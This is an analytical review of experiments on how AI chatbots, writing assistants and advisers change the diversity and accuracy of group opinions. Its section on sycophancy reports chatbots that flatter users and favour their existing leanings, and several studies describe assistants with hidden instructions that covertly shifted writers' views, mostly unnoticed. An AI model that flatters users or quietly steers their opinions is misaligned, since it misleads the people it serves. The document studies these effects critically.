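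However, they report only whether each of these figures differs from zero, not whether the figures differ from one another. The p-value for the video groups (0.008) implies a standard error of about 0.14. The chatbot groups converged by 0.19 points more, which is less than 1.5 times that standard error, so the difference would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance even if the chatbot figure had no sampling error. Members of all three kinds of groups moved closer together, but it is unclear whether the chatbot added to this.

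The chatbot also didn't make people change their minds more overall. Between the start and end of the study, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot condition, 0.76 in the writing condition and 0.79 in the video condition. But the chatbot did make people change their minds earlier. Chatbot users shifted by 0.42 points during the seven minutes of reflection, compared with 0.24 for people who watched the video, and then moved less during the discussion. Someone who measured only the discussion would therefore conclude that the chatbot had made people more stubborn.

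*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports more moderation from a similar kind of dialogue. In two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, an AI held a Socratic dialogue that prompted people to spell out supporting arguments on a contested policy. In the first experiment, on gun regulation related to mental health, the dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, an AI that helped with emotional regulation, or an AI that only corrected grammar. In the second, which compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification, the dialogue led people with extreme positions to moderate them, donate more across party lines and endorse fewer extreme comments. The effects had partly faded a month later.

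The transcripts suggest that people moderated because they considered more perspectives, while the quality of their arguments didn't improve. Li and colleagues found almost the reverse, a small rise in discourse quality with no extra opinion change, although one study scored private dialogues and the other scored group discussions. When people at both extremes consider the other side and move toward the middle, the range of positions in the population can narrow even though each person has a wider view of the issue. Whether this change is an improvement depends on why people moved.

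*Consensus or Diversity?*, a pilot at Delft University of Technology by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared an AI that seeks consensus with one that brings in missing perspectives. Groups discussed two Dutch climate policies, mandatory home energy improvements and offshore wind. The consensus-seeking AI summarized common ground and suggested compromises. The other AI used profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people in the Netherlands. Every few minutes, it chose a kind of person whose view was missing from the chat and raised that person's likely objections, with evidence from a set of documents.

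With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the missing-perspective AI, most groups became more moderate. This would fit the drift toward the majority in the Habermas Machine experiments. But the pilot had only 16 students and no condition without an AI, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive, not conclusive.

Even in this pilot, success meant that groups moved toward the middle. None of these experiments reports a group that ended with a wider range of positions than it started with. An AI that adds arguments might still preserve the range of positions by keeping members from drifting toward the majority. Testing this would require tracking each member's position.

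### Does it matter who disagrees?

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not the advocate believes the argument. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the technique encourages discussion but lacks authenticity, and it can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group. An AI can take over the role without risking anyone's standing, but it may not solve the authenticity problem, because the other members know it was built to object.

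The first experiment to use an LLM as a devil's advocate in AI-assisted groups had mixed results. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, a question with a known answer. Every group saw a prediction from an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In four of the five conditions, a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, also joined the chat. Depending on the condition, it argued against either the AI's prediction or the initial majority's view, and it either posted three criticisms at the start or responded to members throughout.

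Only the advocate that kept responding and argued against the AI made groups detectably more accurate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269, which barely excludes zero. Even if none of the four advocates worked, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one such result. Arguing against the majority had no detectable effect. Yet members of the groups with the successful advocate rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a group's satisfaction may be a poor guide to whether dissent is helping. Later facilitators have also used devil's advocate messages, as in the hiring task, but only alongside other interventions.

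A more direct clue comes from an experiment in which an AI sometimes voiced a real member's dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option and told the seniors they could award the junior a bonus. In one condition, an AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority. In another, the junior could also send private messages to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

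In *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the seniors often discounted what the AI said. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors had hoped that the AI would give their opinions more weight, and some felt intimidated when the group passed over them. Their average rating of how safe they felt disagreeing was 4.25 out of 7 without an AI, 4.08 when it posted only its own counterarguments, and 3.17 when it could relay their messages. These averages are imprecise because there were only 24 juniors, and the roles were artificial. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an AI can safely speak for people with little power.

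The seniors had some reason to discount the AI. A colleague's sincere disagreement is itself evidence that the majority may be wrong. Suppose the majority is right 80% of the time, and the colleague disagrees in 20% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Once she disagrees, the chance that the majority is right falls to 57% (0.16 divided by 0.28), even before she gives any reasons. A devil's advocate that objects every time leaves the chance at 80%, so only its reasons can count as evidence. The seniors couldn't tell the junior's messages from the AI's automatic objections, which hid the junior's identity but also kept the seniors from knowing that a colleague disagreed.

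A sincere dissenter also makes it easier for others to speak. In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, which Vuk and colleagues cite, people often went along with a group that was unanimously and obviously wrong, but did so much less often when even one other person dissented. A bot can supply the dissenter's argument, but people may not feel that it breaks the unanimity. Consistent with this, the Delft students rated the missing-perspective AI as more helpful than the consensus-seeking one, with a larger gap for adding arguments (5.17 against 3.98) than for reducing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86). In groups that vote, a bot also usually has no vote, unlike a human dissenter.

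A proper test would compare similar groups that hear the same objection from a bot, from a member assigned to argue it, or from a member who believes it. None of these experiments did that, but Li and colleagues offer a rough comparison. In their one-sided groups, discussion made opinions more extreme, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 3 after the video and 0.24 after the chatbot, a difference that could be chance. In groups with a real opponent, opinions barely became more extreme, whether or not members had used the chatbot. The groups also differed in other ways, including their topics. Considering an opponent's reasons for seven minutes beforehand did not reliably stop like-minded people from making one another more extreme, but having a real opponent in the group may have.

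## Do AI writing suggestions make a group's words and ideas more alike?

Members can discount an argument they know came from an AI, but a writing assistant's words appear under a member's name. Suppose the members of a committee each write a comment on the car ban with help from the same assistant. One knows what she thinks and accepts the assistant's phrasing, so the group loses some variety in wording. Another doesn't know where to start, so he builds his comment on the assistant's point about air quality and never raises the delivery problem he would have thought of himself. A third opposes the ban, accepts two reasonable-sounding sentences in its favour, and ends up less opposed, which leaves the group with less disagreement.

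In most experiments on these effects, people wrote alone and researchers compared their writing afterwards. The experiments therefore measure the variety that people would bring to a discussion, before anyone has replied.

### What the measures miss

The most common measure compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text encoder produces. Researchers calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

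Two comments can have similar embeddings even when they take opposite positions. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose there were only two, the first for how much a comment is about cars and the second for how far it supports a ban. "Ban cars from the centre" might be (0.9, 0.3) and "Keep cars in the centre" (0.9, −0.3). Their similarity would be (0.81 − 0.09)/0.90, or 0.8. A rise in similarity can therefore mean that people's positions are closer, or that they chose the same topic or wrote in the same style. Counting shared words can also mislead, because, as *Echoes in AI* (2025) points out, two texts can have few words in common and still convey the same information.

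Researchers can also count distinct ideas, but someone has to decide when two ideas are the same. Counting only unique ideas, those that appear once, doesn't measure how concentrated the rest are. The count is zero both for twenty ideas in ten matching pairs and for twenty copies of one idea, although the first set covers ten concepts and the second covers one. Attitude surveys avoid these problems by asking the writers what they think, but a shift in the average attitude doesn't show whether their views moved closer together.

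### Better ideas, but more of the same ones

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than those written without AI. Writers who scored lower on a separate creativity test gained the most.

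The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its condition rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are small, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI, though that range is a rough benchmark because it depends on only the two most extreme stories. The stories probably converged because writers anchored on the AI's idea. Their stories resembled it about 5% more than stories written without AI resembled a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The increase in similarity was only slightly smaller when writers had access to more ideas, perhaps because the ideas all came from one model.

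The loss can be much larger on a narrow task. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people solved small creative problems with or without ChatGPT. In one, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

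That is the most extreme example, but 37 of the reanalysis's 45 comparisons found significantly less diversity with ChatGPT. All 45 come from only five experiments, so they are not independent. Participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, so people's habits caused some of the overlap. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Lee and Chung's main results from the original data and code. This makes an error in the original calculations unlikely, but those results concern creativity. The loss of diversity still needs a replication with new participants.

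*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ideas for student products with ideas that LLMs produced alone. The LLM ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10% for customers' willingness to buy, but they were less varied as a set. Newer models produced more variety than older ones, though still less than people did. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, or giving a model varied personas and constraints, brought diversity almost up to the human level.

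Ideas that are better on average but more alike may help a company that needs one good product, but they may not help a council considering a car ban. The council gains little from five well-written comments about air quality if they replace the one about disabled residents and the clinic.

The largest summary figure for the loss of diversity comes from *Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025). People working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

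That estimate is weaker than it looks, because it combines only six widely varying results from four studies. Without one outlier, the estimated loss of diversity falls to 0.66. One of the four studies compared stories by people with stories by 60 models, so it measured the variety of the models' own writing, not that of people using them. The estimate also leaves out a large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues that found an increase in diversity, although the meta-analysis includes that experiment in its comparison of human and AI creativity.

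### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tire. Participants saw example ideas before answering. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed down a chain of people. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. When many did, participants' ideas were no more creative, but they differed more from one another, and this diversity grew faster along the chain. A few AI examples had no such effect.

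The result probably differs from Doshi and Hauser's because the control groups differed. Theirs wrote without seeing anyone's ideas, while this one saw only ideas from its own chain, which could keep returning to the same few themes. AI may therefore narrow the ideas of people who would otherwise work independently and widen those of people who would otherwise copy one another. Members of a discussion group are somewhere in between, so it may matter whether they get suggestions before or after they hear from each other. The results could also differ because Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a starting point, whereas these participants saw a list of ideas without asking.

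*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) supports the idea that mixing people and AI leads to more varied stories. It compared networks of people, networks of AI and mixed networks that produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but lost variety over time. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human ones and ended with the most.

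The effect also depends on how much of the work people do themselves. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found that stories were more similar in genre when people only confirmed what the AI had produced, with an average similarity of about 0.59, compared with 0.53 without AI. Similarity did not reliably increase when people helped find ideas and outline the stories. Genre is a coarse measure, because two detective stories can have little else in common.

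Organizers might also preserve diversity by giving each member's assistant different instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment using 300 plots from ten AI personas. It concludes that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same setup rather than from an inherent limit of AI. Evidence on such choices is still limited because, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes, most studies have tested only a few fixed arrangements.

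### Assistants that favour one side

Unlike a story idea, a suggested sentence in a political comment might express an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people in the United States write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

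On average, writers using the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and accepted only 11.5% whole, but their posts were about twice as likely as the control group's to support the assistant's side.

The writers' own answers also shifted in a survey afterwards. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced. Only 10% noticed a slant when the suggestions matched their views, and 30% when they didn't.

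The writers still seem to have disagreed with one another about as much as the control group did. If "no" counts as −1, undecided as 0 and "yes" as 1, the published figures imply that about 25% of the people with the favourable assistant still answered "no", compared with 33% of the control group. The variance of the answers would be about 0.66, compared with 0.68 in the control group. Committees using this assistant would therefore disagree internally about as much as before, but they would all lean further in the same direction. On a question with a correct answer, averaging the committees' answers would not remove the error caused by this shared lean.

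Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the effect on more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an assistant biased in favour of standardized tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who read the same kind of arguments as a list before writing changed their opinions less, so the content of the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. It could also be that people skim a list but can't easily ignore text that appears as they type.

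The second experiment fixed a weakness of the earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, which had not asked participants for their opinions before they wrote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks in advance, then had people write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while the control group's did not move. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. How long the effect lasts is unknown.

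All these assistants had instructions to take a side, so the experiments show what a strong bias can do. In the first study, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, but they may still favor one side. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for this with nearly 2.5 million writing requests that combine 212 political issues with templates from real conversations. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models it covers leaned the same way in US politics. Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured how much this kind of bias influences people who write with an assistant.

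### Words that carry over into conversation

An assistant's vocabulary may also spread into conversations people have without it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in two randomized experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made its tone either warm or formal, so one group often saw words like "sorry" and the other often saw words like "regarding". Each person then had a five-minute face-to-face interview about how a customer service team should handle complaints.

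People discussing complaints will use some of the same words with or without AI. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each participant's speech with the words that participant had seen from ChatGPT, and with the words a random participant in the other condition had seen. An average utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own set and 2.79 with the other participant's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only one extra word in about five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but neither this difference nor their estimate of a 16% increase supports that description.

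In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. They heard messages from an "AI" that was really a set of recordings. The researchers varied whether the messages were helpful and whether the voice sounded human or robotic. They measured four things:

- **Vocabulary.** After the AI used a term for a central part of the puzzle, that term's share of the team's mentions rose by 6 percentage points more than for parts the AI had not just mentioned. The rise was 15 points with a helpful, human-sounding voice and about zero with an unhelpful, robotic one.
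- **Attention.** Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned. This is what one would expect after a hint from anyone.
- **Mental models.** Members answered a survey about how far they agreed on strategy. Agreement was similar in the two helpful conditions. When the messages were unhelpful, it was lower with the human-sounding voice and higher with the robotic one.
- **Social cohesion.** The researchers treated frequent use of pronouns such as "we" as a sign of cohesion. By that measure, cohesion was strongest with the unhelpful, robotic voice and low with the unhelpful, human-sounding one. Riedl and colleagues suggest that teams drew together against an AI they could easily treat as an outsider.

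The result for mental models is uncertain. Riedl and colleagues report F(3,65) = 5.5 with a p-value of 0.041, but that F-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, so at least one figure must be wrong. The degrees of freedom also show that the test treated the 69 participants as independent, although they worked in teams, with only five teams per condition. Every team heard the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI made members' understanding more or less alike.

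Riedl and colleagues think a sheet of written instructions would probably have similar effects. But someone can check an instruction sheet before handing it out, while an LLM's wording changes with every conversation. A team that has one name for each symbol in a puzzle can also coordinate more easily, which is a benefit of shared vocabulary that text comparisons miss.

### Keeping disagreeing people in the same group

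A group can become more uniform without anyone changing their mind if the people who disagree leave. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports on 80 sessions in which a total of 711 people discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four. After each of four three-minute rounds, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

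In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. An "individual" assistant received only the participant's position, with instructions to reinforce it, "even if it is divisive". A "relational" assistant also received the other group members' positions. It suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground while staying consistent with the participant's view.

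Huq and colleagues measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which is 1 if everyone is grouped with people who share their opinion and about 0 if people are grouped at random. The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session with the relational assistant, while it stayed level or rose slightly without AI. The individual assistant did not reliably change the correlation, but groups' average opinions drifted further apart than they did without AI.

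So AI did help keep disagreeing people together, provided it took the others' views into account. About a third of participants changed groups after each round, with no reliable difference between conditions, so the assistant seems to have affected where people went more than how often they moved. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance, so the groups became more mixed mostly because people moved between them. However, the increase in the range of opinions within groups was not quite statistically significant on its own (p = 0.07).

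The reason is probably a friendlier tone. Messages were more positive with the relational assistant, including those that people wrote themselves. Groups that exchanged many positive messages also tended to become more diverse in the next round, though this is only a correlation. In May 2026, Huq and colleagues added sessions in which participants saw the same advice to acknowledge others and look for common ground, but got no suggested messages. Segregation did not fall in these sessions. The comparison is not fully randomized, because they took place about nine months after the others, but it suggests that ready-made messages help people act on the advice more than seeing the advice alone does.

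Members of a jury or a company committee can't leave as easily as strangers in a chat, so those who feel unwelcome are more likely to go quiet than to leave. This experiment did not test whether friendlier messages would keep them talking. A cooperative tone could also make a serious disagreement look minor.

### Similar wording, different judgments

GPT-4o wrote 37% of the messages in the sessions with the relational assistant. When participants used a suggestion from either kind of assistant, they sent it unchanged 96% of the time. Yet very few people changed their position, so one model can write much of a group's discussion without bringing its members to the same view, at least over twelve minutes.

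Terwiesch and colleagues separated wording from content more directly. They had an AI rewrite people's product ideas in its own style, then asked potential customers whether they would buy the products. The rewriting made no meaningful difference to their answers. A more uniform style therefore doesn't necessarily affect what readers think of the ideas, although style has less room to influence readers in a product description than in a political argument.

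Judgments can also shift without any change in wording. In the experiment on standardized tests, about 30% of the people with the biased assistant accepted none of its suggestions. Their opinions still moved toward its side, though a check for AI phrasing in their essays would have found nothing. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in this experiment, those who rejected every suggestion probably started out less favourable to the tests, and the comparison would understate the effect on them.

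The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues offers the best evidence on how closely changes in people's writing match changes in their opinions, because it measured both. The assistant shifted the opinions expressed in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, but their survey answers by only about 0.2. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the shift in the posts seems to have been more than twice as large. Anyone who judged a group's opinions from its comments, as officials running a consultation may have to, would therefore overestimate how much its members had changed their minds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a problem in its own right, defining distortion by how readers perceive the writer and the writer's opinions, not by how the text has changed.

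## What happens when each member asks an AI for advice in private?

A company wants to forecast a new product's sales by averaging estimates from 25 employees. Before answering, each employee privately asks the same chatbot, which gives them all the same figure. This advice can make every employee's estimate more accurate and still make the average less accurate.

### Better members, worse average

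Suppose the employees' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20, while the AI's error has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to theirs. Neither tends to err in a particular direction. An employee's expected squared error is then 20², or 400, and the AI's is 100. If an employee gives the AI's figure a weight of w and their own estimate the remaining 1 − w, their expected squared error is

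100w² + 400(1 − w)²

An employee's squared error is lowest when w, the weight they give the AI's estimate, is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. At that weight the error is 64 + 16 = 80, four fifths less than the 400 they would have without the AI. Employees who want to be accurate should therefore rely mostly on the AI.

Averaging 25 estimates divides the employees' own part of the error by 25. It does nothing to the AI's part, which is the same in every estimate. The squared error of the company's average is therefore

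100w² + (400/25)(1 − w)²

Without AI, w is 0 and the squared error of the average is 16. With w at 0.8, it is 64 + 0.64, or about 65. The advice has cut each employee's squared error to a fifth but quadrupled the squared error of the average. Any two employees' errors have a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8, so the 25 of them perform like about 1.2 independent judges.

The company's average is most accurate when employees give the AI a small weight, with w equal to 16/(16 + 100), or about 0.14. This lowers the average's squared error from 16 to 13.8. But each employee's own squared error would then be about 299, so employees who earn a bonus for personal accuracy have no reason to choose that weight.

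For some groups, the same advice improves both the members' estimates and their average. At a weight of 0.8, the advice adds 64 to the group's squared error and removes 96% of the squared error the group had before, so it improves the average if the unaided squared error is above 64/0.96, or about 67. For five employees with independent errors, the unaided squared error is just above this threshold, at 400/5 = 80. A larger group can also exceed the threshold if its members' errors are correlated. With 25 people and a correlation of 0.3, the squared error of the unaided average is (400/25) × (1 + 24 × 0.3), or 131.2. With advice, it falls to 64 + 0.04 × 131.2, or about 69.

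| Group | Squared error of the average without AI | With AI at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people, independent errors | 16 | 64.6 |
| 5 people, independent errors | 80 | 67.2 |
| 25 people, errors correlated at 0.3 | 131.2 | 69.2 |

So shared advice harms a group if its members' errors would have cancelled out, but helps if they tend to make the same errors. In this example, it helps the 25 employees once the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.13, which could easily happen among colleagues who read the same reports.

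The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to people's. LLMs learn from human writing, so they may share some human mistakes. In the last case, if the AI's error had a correlation of 0.4 with each employee's, the group's squared error would fall only to about 95. An adviser whose errors differed from people's would help more, but people may not listen to it. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids whose errors resembled human errors with aids whose errors were the opposite. People were more likely to accept good advice from the human-like aids and more likely to reject bad advice from the others.

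The harm comes from sharing one adviser. If each of the 25 employees had a different AI, equally accurate and with independent errors, their individual squared errors would still be 80, but the squared error of their average would be 80/25, or 3.2. In practice, different models' errors may not be close to independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that research on LLM forecasting has focused on accuracy rather than on how correlated models' errors are.

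### Crowds of advised people

Researchers had found evidence of this tradeoff before LLM chatbots became common. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) combined a mathematical model with experiments in which people received advice from an AI. The advice made individuals more accurate and their answers more alike. It also reduced "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, crowds that received AI advice did far worse than crowds without it. Personalizing the advice worked well for both individuals and crowds, as the example with 25 different AIs would suggest.

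The evidence from LLMs is less clear. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had instructions to follow the practices of highly accurate forecasters, while the other's had instructions that made it overconfident and led it to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so no group worked without AI.

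Both GPT-4 assistants made individuals more accurate. The results for the crowd depended on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people may have confused with the price of Bitcoin. The table shows errors in standard deviations, with and without that question.

| Assistant | Individual error | Crowd error | Individual error without Bitcoin | Crowd error without Bitcoin |
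|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Excluding the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant cut individual error by 29% but nearly doubled crowd error, as in the example of the 25 employees. When the researchers asked this assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, and its forecast for migrants was nearly six times the true number. So its advice could have replaced scattered errors with smaller errors in the same direction. The careful assistant reduced both kinds of error, so shared advice doesn't have to make a crowd less accurate if the advice is good enough.

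But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. When all six questions are included, the crowd that used the overconfident assistant was the most accurate. They reasonably conclude that the effect on crowds is unclear. Their measure of crowd error is also hard to interpret. They say it is based on the median forecast, but their description of the calculation could also mean the median of people's individual errors. If guesses are spread widely but evenly around the truth, the error of the median forecast is zero, while the median individual error is large.

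### An AI that takes the user's side

In these examples, advice makes people's answers more alike. Many researchers expect advice to make answers less alike because of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, agree with them and favour arguments for what they already want to do. Two committee members who lean opposite ways on the car ban might each consult a sycophantic chatbot and arrive at the meeting disagreeing more.

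Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 people in the United States and 30 decisions. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out someone's tax, and others depended on preferences, such as how much money to give a stranger. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving a substantial amount or toward giving little or nothing. They then either decided without AI or chatted about the decision for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One was told to behave like an ordinary consumer chatbot. The other was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The researchers randomly assigned one of these three conditions for each decision.

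Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supporting the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence for most individual tasks was weak. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors also fell by 0.12 standard deviations.

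Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect on the gap, and 82.3% expected it to widen. On the slightly different measure used for this comparison, the gap narrowed by 0.134 standard deviations, and only 10% of the researchers expected it to narrow that much. Before making their predictions, they had read an explanation of sycophancy and been told to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, which may have led more of them to predict a wider gap.

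With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing nearly disappeared, at 0.03 standard deviations, but people did not end up reliably further apart than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the tasks' standard opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, but less strongly than this chatbot, and sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024.

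Conlon and Schwardmann think the biased chatbot brought people together because it gave them useful information and they allowed for its flattery. Suppose a chatbot's best estimate is 50, and it shifts its advice by 10 toward whatever the user prefers. It tells a user who prefers a higher number 60 and one who prefers a lower number 40. If both expect the shift and correct for it, both arrive at 50. If the chatbot unexpectedly shifts its advice by 20, they hear 70 and 30, and correcting by 10 leaves them at 60 and 40. This would explain why extra sycophancy weakened the convergence.

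Several results fit this account. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and in tasks where a larger share of its arguments opposed the user's leaning. It did not narrow more in longer chats, so extra time to think is a less likely cause. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more, perhaps because they knew to expect flattery. But frequent users may trust AI more, and people who already doubted their leaning may have prompted the chatbot to give more opposing arguments. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment didn't measure how much flattery people expected.

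The narrowing reduces variety only slightly. If half the people lean each way, then without AI the difference between the two sides accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in choices. Narrowing that difference by 0.22 would reduce the total variance by about 10%, provided people on the same side still differed from one another as much as before. Conlon and Schwardmann do not report whether they did.

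Their main measure also can't detect shared error, which matters most for a group. If the chatbot moved everyone ten points too high on some task, the gap between the two sides would stay the same. The gain in individual accuracy doesn't rule this out, since the 25 employees also became more accurate while acquiring a shared error. Comparing the average answer to each objective task with and without the chatbot would show whether it helped or harmed the crowd, but Conlon and Schwardmann do not report this comparison.

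### Asking several AIs

A member could try to avoid one AI's mistakes by asking several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 people in an online experiment in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Each time, they answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer.

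The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Every tree was right in exactly 70% of cases, while people were right 64% of the time before seeing advice.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task. People usually became more confident after getting advice, however many advisers they had.

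Agreement among the advisers had a larger effect. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of three advisers.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority right: people who switched to its answer** | | | |
| All three agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Two against one | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Majority wrong: people who kept their own right answer** | | | |
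| All three agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Two against one | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When the advisers agreed, people were more likely to correct a wrong answer but also more likely to abandon a right one. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell when one of the three dissented. These rates suggest that if a committee consulted the same three advisers about someone's income and all three were wrong, only about one in five of the members who started with the right answer would keep it.

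With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. On reoffending, people who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 38% when the advisers split four to one, and 21% when they split three to two. Advice that was split three to two did not reliably make people more accurate on any task.

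Tsuchiya and Baba attribute these patterns partly to pressure to conform. But agreement is also evidence. Sasahara and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence it provides when advisers err independently and each is right with probability p. If the majority is ahead by d votes, the chance that it is right is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

When p is 0.7, the chance that the majority is right rises from 70% for a lead of one vote to 99% for a lead of five. Only the size of the lead matters, so a three-to-two split is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, and an eight-to-six split is no stronger than two advisers who agree. People who pay less attention to a close split may therefore be reasoning well.

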